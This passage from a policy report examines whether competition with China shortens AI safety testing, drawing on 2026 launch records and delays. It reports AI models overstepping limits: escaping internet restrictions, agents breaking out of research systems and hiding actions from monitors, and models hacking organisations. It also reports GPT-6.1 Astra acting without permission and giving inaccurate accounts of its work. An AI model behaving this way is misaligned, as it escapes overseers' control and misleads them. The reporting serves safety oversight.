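The limits would rely partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. For a text of *n* tokens it is

exp(−(1/*n*) Σ log p(*y*ₜ | *y*₁, …, *y*ₜ₋₁))

where p is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. A model that always gave the right token a probability of one in eight would have a perplexity of 8, and a better model would have a lower value. The result depends on the text and on how the model divides it into tokens. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledges that values are hard to compare between laboratories and miss gains from step-by-step reasoning, according to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026).

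OpenAI did not specify who would enforce the limits or what part governments would play. Outsiders cannot verify the perplexity values it has published for its own models, because they come from the company's internal code. Anyone with enough computing power could measure the perplexity of an open-weight Chinese model.

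## What launch records and insiders show about shortened testing

Safety frameworks set out what developers may do when a rival is close, but only launch records can show whether developers test less. The most useful facts are how long outside testers had the model, how soon the developer released the final version after finishing it, which planned tests it dropped, and whether it published its safety results late or not at all.

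Outside access is the easiest of these to judge because it has a standard. The EU's code of practice calls for signatories to give evaluators at least 20 business days for most tests, according to *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026). *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) reports that pre-launch access has rarely begun more than a few weeks before release, and that evaluators hardly ever see a model's training data or internal workings.

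Short access makes rare behaviour easy to miss. If a model does something dangerous in a share *p* of its tasks, the chance that testers see it at least once in *n* tasks is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

If the behaviour occurs in one task out of 1,000 and the testers can run 100 tasks a day, they have a 39% chance of seeing it in five days and an 86% chance in 20 days. With four times as many computers, they could run all 2,000 tasks in five days, so a shorter test isn't always weaker. But more computers don't help much if the testers need time to work out what to look for. During a long test, though, the developer may keep changing the model and release a version that nobody outside has tried.

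The table lists some prominent launches from both countries. A dash means that no figure appears to be public.

| Model | Known time before launch | Safety results at launch |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI o3, April 2025 | Days for some testers | System card |
| DeepSeek V3.2, December 2025 | — | None mentioned in the system card |
| Claude Mythos Preview, April 2026 | 42 days of use by Anthropic's staff | System card |
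| Kimi K3, July 2026 | — | —, first government results a week later |
| GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 | At least 27 days after OpenAI's first warning about its hacking skills | System card |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, September 2026 | — | None in the announcement |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, October 2026 | — | Hacking scores by the time the weights came out |

Even the American figures measure different things. Staff who use a model for six weeks are not necessarily testing it for dangers, and OpenAI may have given outsiders access to Astra for only part of the 27 days. The gaps in the Chinese data are a bigger problem, because nobody can show that a developer has shortened its tests without knowing how long they used to take.

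### Launches brought forward

Sam Altman made the clearest promise to speed up because of a Chinese model. In late January 2025, a week after DeepSeek launched R1, he called it impressive and wrote that OpenAI would "pull up some releases", according to Business Standard's *DeepSeek's AI model impresses, but OpenAI's Sam Altman promises better* (2025). DeepSeek's app had just become the most popular free app in Apple's store, according to The Hill's *OpenAI's Sam Altman calls DeepSeek model 'impressive'*. Altman didn't say which releases would come early or how OpenAI would save the time. A company can launch early without cutting testing, for example by leaving out features or offering a model to fewer users at first. His post is therefore good evidence that R1 affected OpenAI's schedule but weak evidence that it affected testing.

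Less than three months later, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had cut safety testing from months to days. According to The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development*, testers had six months for GPT-4, released in 2023, but only days for o3. People involved said tests were less thorough and had too few resources. One current tester called the change "reckless", according to City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in 'reckless' AI push*, and some researchers inside OpenAI said the company no longer rigorously tested whether its models could help with biological weapons.

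OpenAI answered that it relied on automated tests and tested nearly final versions of its models. Automation could justify some of the cut in testing time, since a computer can repeat in hours what took people weeks with GPT-4. Automation is a weaker answer to testers who say they lacked resources, and testing a nearly final version can miss problems that the last round of training introduces. However, the testers were unnamed, and no published schedule of the o3 tests confirms their account.

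The Financial Times' sources said OpenAI wanted to keep up with its American rivals Meta, Google and xAI. In Washington, OpenAI had emphasised competition with China. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* quotes its March 2025 warning to the White House science office about "a Chinese Communist Party determined to overtake us by 2030". The testers may not have known why OpenAI's leaders chose particular launch dates, but if they were right, China featured more in OpenAI's lobbying than in its decisions about testing.

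In December 2025 OpenAI declared an internal "code red" in response to Google's Gemini 3, according to Transformer's *The problem with DeepSeek*. This is another sign that American rivals can change OpenAI's priorities quickly, although Transformer didn't report any effect on safety tests.

If Chinese competition pushes US developers to shorten testing, the effect should have been clearest in the summer of 2026. The Los Angeles Times counted five major Chinese launches in eight weeks, including Kimi K3. On 29 July, Trump told reporters that he had to be careful "in both ways" about restricting American AI because he didn't want the country to "come in second to China", The Business Times reported.

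Trump was talking about government restrictions and did not ask companies to test less. His administration had taken Anthropic's best models offline the month before. No American developer appears to have said it moved up a launch because of Kimi K3. OpenAI slowed down just as the Chinese models were getting the most attention.

### Why American developers slowed down in 2026

| What stopped or slipped | How long | Reason given |
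|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, June | Temporarily offline | US government order |
| OpenAI's reinforcement learning on models meant for release, summer | Two weeks | Hugging Face break-in and Astra's possible hacking skills |
| OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Until 28 August | New security requirements |
| Parts of GPT-6 Astra's development and release | Several weeks | Stronger protection against hacking |
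| Training and tool use of OpenAI's most capable models, September | 11 days | A model in training got onto the internet |
| GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October | Not released | Poor results in safety tests |
| Training of Anthropic's next model, November | At least six weeks | Higher safety standard |

Incidents account for more of these delays than government orders do. OpenAI said in August that it had paused because of the July break-in at Hugging Face and early signs that Astra might reach the Critical level in cybersecurity. It described "great cost and delays to frontier research" and estimated that its new monitoring used about a fifth as much computing power as the work being monitored. Experts estimated that the computing needed to investigate the attack cost between $4 million and $15 million, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). Fortune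 also reported that work on customer products continued, so OpenAI could still sell its existing models during the pause.

Astra's delay looks more like caution, because the model had no part in the Hugging Face attack. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) quotes a White House official as saying that OpenAI had "voluntarily informed the administration" of its plans. So officials did not order the delay, but OpenAI had recently seen what they did to Anthropic and had good reason to act first.

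The work on Astra's safeguards produced measurable improvements. In tests that tried to trick the models into helping with hacking, Astra refused 91.5% of requests and GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59%. In another test, inspired by the Hugging Face attack, Sol tried to attack the surrounding systems in 56% of cases when its normal safeguards were off, while Astra never did. OpenAI ran both tests itself, and some of Astra's improvement came from research that began well before the delay.

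OpenAI's second pause followed another escape, on 20 September, when a model in training got past its internet restrictions and contacted a public chatbot. OpenAI's monitoring raised an alert after 15 minutes, but the company took about another two and a half hours to stop the training run, according to Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns*. Under a standard OpenAI announced in August for its most serious alerts, staff should pause the activity if they cannot rule out a real problem within 30 minutes. Either OpenAI did not give this alert the highest priority or its staff missed the standard.

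OpenAI resumed training on 1 October after an 11-day pause. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reported that during the pause, the company had teams of AI agents try to escape from its research systems. They succeeded by exploiting badly configured services and previously unknown software flaws, including one in Brotli, a widely used compression tool. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* reported that METR and Redwood Research had separately found a way for agents to hide hundreds of actions from OpenAI's monitors. OpenAI said it had fixed the flaws affecting its production safeguards, but the two groups had not checked the fixes. Finding so many weaknesses in 11 days suggests that OpenAI had not tested its systems hard enough before.

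GPT-6.1 Astra is the best example of a developer cancelling a launch because of its own tests. The model sometimes continued a task without asking permission and did not always report accurately what it had done. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, told The Wall Street Journal that it "didn't quite meet the bar". The Free Press Journal's *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor': OpenAI Scraps GPT-6.1 Astra Launch Over Safety Concerns* reports that the model did worse than its predecessor on two safety evaluations, which OpenAI did not name. News of the decision came on the day OpenAI's closest rival, Anthropic, launched Claude Sonnet 5.5.

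OpenAI was also under legal and political pressure. Florida's attorney general had asked a court to stop it from deploying new models without outside safety checks, and a Senate hearing on rogue AI agents was due the same week, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI Shelves Next-Gen 'GPT-6.1 Astra' Over Safety Failures*. Fifty days after the news, OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra, even though the new model's system card reported that it more often left out obstacles when describing its work. GPT-6.1 may have failed tests for something more serious, but outsiders can't tell how bad a result has to be before OpenAI cancels a launch.

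Two other developers reported delays in the summer. Anthropic wrote in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* on 31 August that it had halted outside hacking evaluations and paused its riskier reinforcement learning environments for several weeks. A month earlier it had disclosed that Claude had hacked three organisations. KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model* lists this among several such incidents. Meta's Muse had also broken into another company's systems during a test, and in September Mark Zuckerberg cited safety and security concerns for delaying a Muse model, according to ETV Bharat. He suggested that the industry as a whole did not need to slow down.

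Anthropic announced another delay on 30 November, when Dario Amodei said the company had moved the start of pretraining for its next model from November to January. He said no incident or credible suspicion of one had prompted the decision, Mathur reported in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*. More than 100 additional employees were moving to safety work, and the company had already fixed over 18,000 security problems in its systems. Amodei might extend the delay if he is not satisfied with progress by January, according to Johnson (2026) in *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security*.

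Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* also described the decision as a pause in releases. But Anthropic had launched Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 only three weeks earlier and could keep selling them while it prepared to train their successor. It promised to wait 14 days before using any newly trained model for research on future ones. This wait is shorter than the EU's 20 business days, but it applies before internal use, which most release rules don't cover.

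Most of these delays affected training, and a training pause does not guarantee longer testing before launch. A developer could make its research systems much safer and still give outsiders only a few days to test the finished model. Of the companies' own delays, only those of Astra and GPT-6.1 clearly involved safety work that changed what customers got and when.

### What Chinese developers publish about testing

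Moonshot, DeepSeek, Alibaba and Z.ai do not appear to publish when they finish their flagship models. For open-weight models, the time between offering the model as a service and publishing its weights is a partial substitute. During this time, outsiders can test the model, and the developer can still correct it or withhold the weights.

Moonshot launched Kimi K3 on 16 July and planned to publish its weights by the 27th, 11 days later. UK AISI and CAISI published their first results on the 23rd, which gave Moonshot four days to react before that date. Moonshot released the weights of K3.1 Pro 12 days after launching it. DeepSeek published V4.1 Flash's weights on launch day, so outsiders had no time to test the model before its weights were public. Alibaba offered a preview of Qwen4-Max some weeks before the full version, but kept the weights private.

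The research firm SemiAnalysis examined 857 models that nine leading Chinese companies released between 2021 and 15 September 2026. It found published safety results for 31 of them, and only nine of those models had results by launch, according to The Indian Express' *China AI developers publish safety tests for just 3.6% of model releases*. SemiAnalysis did not count general claims that a company had tested a model.

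The percentages, 3.6% and 1.1%, probably make the leading models look worse than they are. Nine companies released the 857 models in under six years, so the total must include many small models and variants that pose little danger. SemiAnalysis also gave no comparable figure for American developers, who don't publish a system card for every minor model either. A narrower but more useful finding from the same report is that no major Chinese developer had released a frontier text model with published tests for all three of cyber, biological and loss-of-control risks. OpenAI and Anthropic regularly publish such tests with their flagship models.

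When a system card includes no safety results, it is hard to tell whether the developer skipped testing or kept the results private. Transformer found no safety evaluation in DeepSeek V3.2's system card and acknowledged that either was possible. It said skipping the tests would be "extremely irresponsible", but thought the model probably wasn't capable enough to be dangerous. The article also warned that missing results help American companies argue for cutting corners on safety, because safeguards on one model seem less worthwhile if a rival releases a dangerous model anyway.

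Independent ratings are slightly more favorable to the Chinese companies. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025) placed none of them in its top three, but its reviewers praised the content labels and incident reports that Chinese rules require. They thought these rules made Chinese companies more accountable than Western ones in some areas. They also found a persistent gap between companies' published frameworks and their practices, and doubted that the American developers' outside reviewers were independent.

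Some Chinese models are also tested outside the companies that develop them. CAICT, the state research institute, has run safety evaluations since April 2024 and recruits companies through an industry alliance, according to ChinAI's *CAICT launches 2026 AI Safety Evaluations*. Its 2026 round includes a test of how independently AI can write code. Because of these evaluations, Chinese companies probably know more about their models' risks than they put in launch announcements, but the evaluations don't show how long a company tested a model before release.

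No reported delay of a Chinese flagship appears to have been for safety. Reports attributed the delays to chips and, for Z.ai's GLM-5.5, also to stronger defences against distillation. Moonshot's decision to cut K3.1 Pro's hacking skills is the nearest Chinese equivalent to the American cases, and nothing suggests that it changed the launch date. However, a Chinese company that quietly held back a model for safety reasons would leave no public trace, especially if it did so at officials' request.

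### What executives and engineers say about slowing down

In a September essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei called on developers to slow down. Qian quotes his argument that American companies can slow down only by as much as their lead over "authoritarian regimes", because Chinese projects would otherwise pull ahead. He therefore wants to keep that lead as large as possible, in practice through chip controls and measures against distillation. In November he repeated that "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first".

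The argument is consistent, but it includes no point at which the lead is large enough. Qian asked people in Washington how far ahead the United States would have to be before it could slow down, and none had a clear answer. She suspects most would always want a larger lead. If so, better export controls would not lead to more time for testing.

ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* suggests that the United States might keep its lead even if it slowed down. It estimates that Chinese developers are six to seven months behind and would be 13 to 14 months behind if they could not learn from American models. If American companies held finished models for six more months of testing, Chinese developers would also have to wait about six months longer to learn from them, so the real gap might hardly change. Limits on computing power or on the use of AI in research would shrink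 the US lead, but probably not eliminate it.

This is encouraging for anyone who wants longer tests, but it relies on an uncertain estimate of how much Chinese developers gain by following. They would still learn from stolen secrets and departing employees even if a model stayed unreleased. Longer tests would also make the United States look weaker, because public leaderboards would compare new Chinese models with older American ones. Politicians who saw the gap shrink might demand faster launches.

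Beijing rejected Amodei's proposal. Foreign Ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun said that "threat narratives" and "malicious competition" made cooperation on AI rules harder, Mint reported. Global Times, a Communist Party newspaper, called the plan to contain Chinese AI an "unrealistic delusion". Its longer article, *How US AI executives' calls for a safety slowdown*, argued that the leading American companies wanted to turn a short-term advantage into permanent barriers to others. It noted that Amodei's essay appeared a day after news of Anthropic's plans to go public, and that the company was still buying enormous amounts of computing power.

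Global Times has an obvious reason to attack Anthropic, but some Westerners made similar criticisms. David Sacks called the proposal "regulatory capture". In the Tom's Hardware article *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem*, Max von Thun of the Open Markets Institute, which campaigns against monopolies, said that many of the companies' safety concerns were "very genuinely held", but that cheaper rivals threatened their business. Anthropic's November delay weakens the accusation that it only wanted others to slow down, but it announced the delay after its shares had started trading, when bad news could no longer hurt the share sale.

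Although Beijing is hostile to the proposal, the policy analyst Kendra Schaefer argued on the Trivium China Podcast episode *China Isn't Ignoring AI risk. It's rejecting America's Version of It* that China takes AI risk seriously but won't accept that its own progress is the problem. She thought a major security incident could change Beijing's view of open-weight releases, and she expected the government would then restrict access rather than share what had happened. An account linked to the state broadcaster had already proposed in the summer that access to future models should depend on how dangerous they are.

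Chinese engineers rarely speak publicly about the pace of development. One who worked on DeepSeek's V4.1 models rejected Amodei's call to slow down because he did not trust Anthropic or OpenAI to keep advanced AI open and affordable, according to NDTV Profit's *16 AI Models In One Month*. He did not say how long DeepSeek should test its models. The call had little visible effect in either country. Ten leading Chinese companies launched 16 models in September, and NDTV's *Despite Warnings Global AI Development Is Racing On* counts at least 10 to 12 models launched or updated by the main American developers that month.

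### Pressure from China or from other American companies?

Amodei's estimates suggest that American rivals matter more than Chinese ones in day-to-day decisions. He wrote in November that the leading American companies are often a few months apart, while the gap between American and Chinese models is usually six to 12 months. By those figures, a six-week delay uses up between an eighth and a quarter of Anthropic's lead over China. If its lead over the next American company is three months, the same delay uses up almost half. The testers' account of o3, OpenAI's "code red" and the race model's result that the closest rival limits a leader's precautions also suggest that American rivals matter more.

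China's influence is easier to see in politics. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* describes how the House of Representatives passed a ten-year ban on state regulation of AI in May 2025, with supporters warning that the United States would otherwise lose to China. The ban never became law. Such arguments help to keep testing voluntary, which leaves companies free to shorten it when an American rival is about to launch. Pressure from China and from American rivals can therefore reinforce each other. The same may be true in China, where competition among domestic developers had shortened timelines, according to the Los Angeles Times.

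Launch dates alone can't show whether the pressure came from Chinese or American rivals. With 16 Chinese releases and at least ten American ones in a single month, almost any American launch will fall within a few days of rival releases from both countries. An analyst would need to know when the developer had planned to launch, which tests it had planned, which it completed, and when testers received the model. Internal messages about why a date changed would be even more useful. Courts might obtain some of this evidence in the cases against OpenAI, and outside evaluators who work inside the companies could record the dates as they change.

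Washington's November rule on rented chips may show more directly whether fear of China shortens American testing. Moonshot and Z.ai's reported problems suggest that the rule could delay Chinese flagship models in 2027. If it does, and fear of China is the main pressure, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google should start giving testers more time. If they mainly fear one another, testing should still get shorter whenever one of them is about to launch. The incidents of 2026 complicate this comparison because they have given every American developer a reason to test for longer, whatever its Chinese competitors do.
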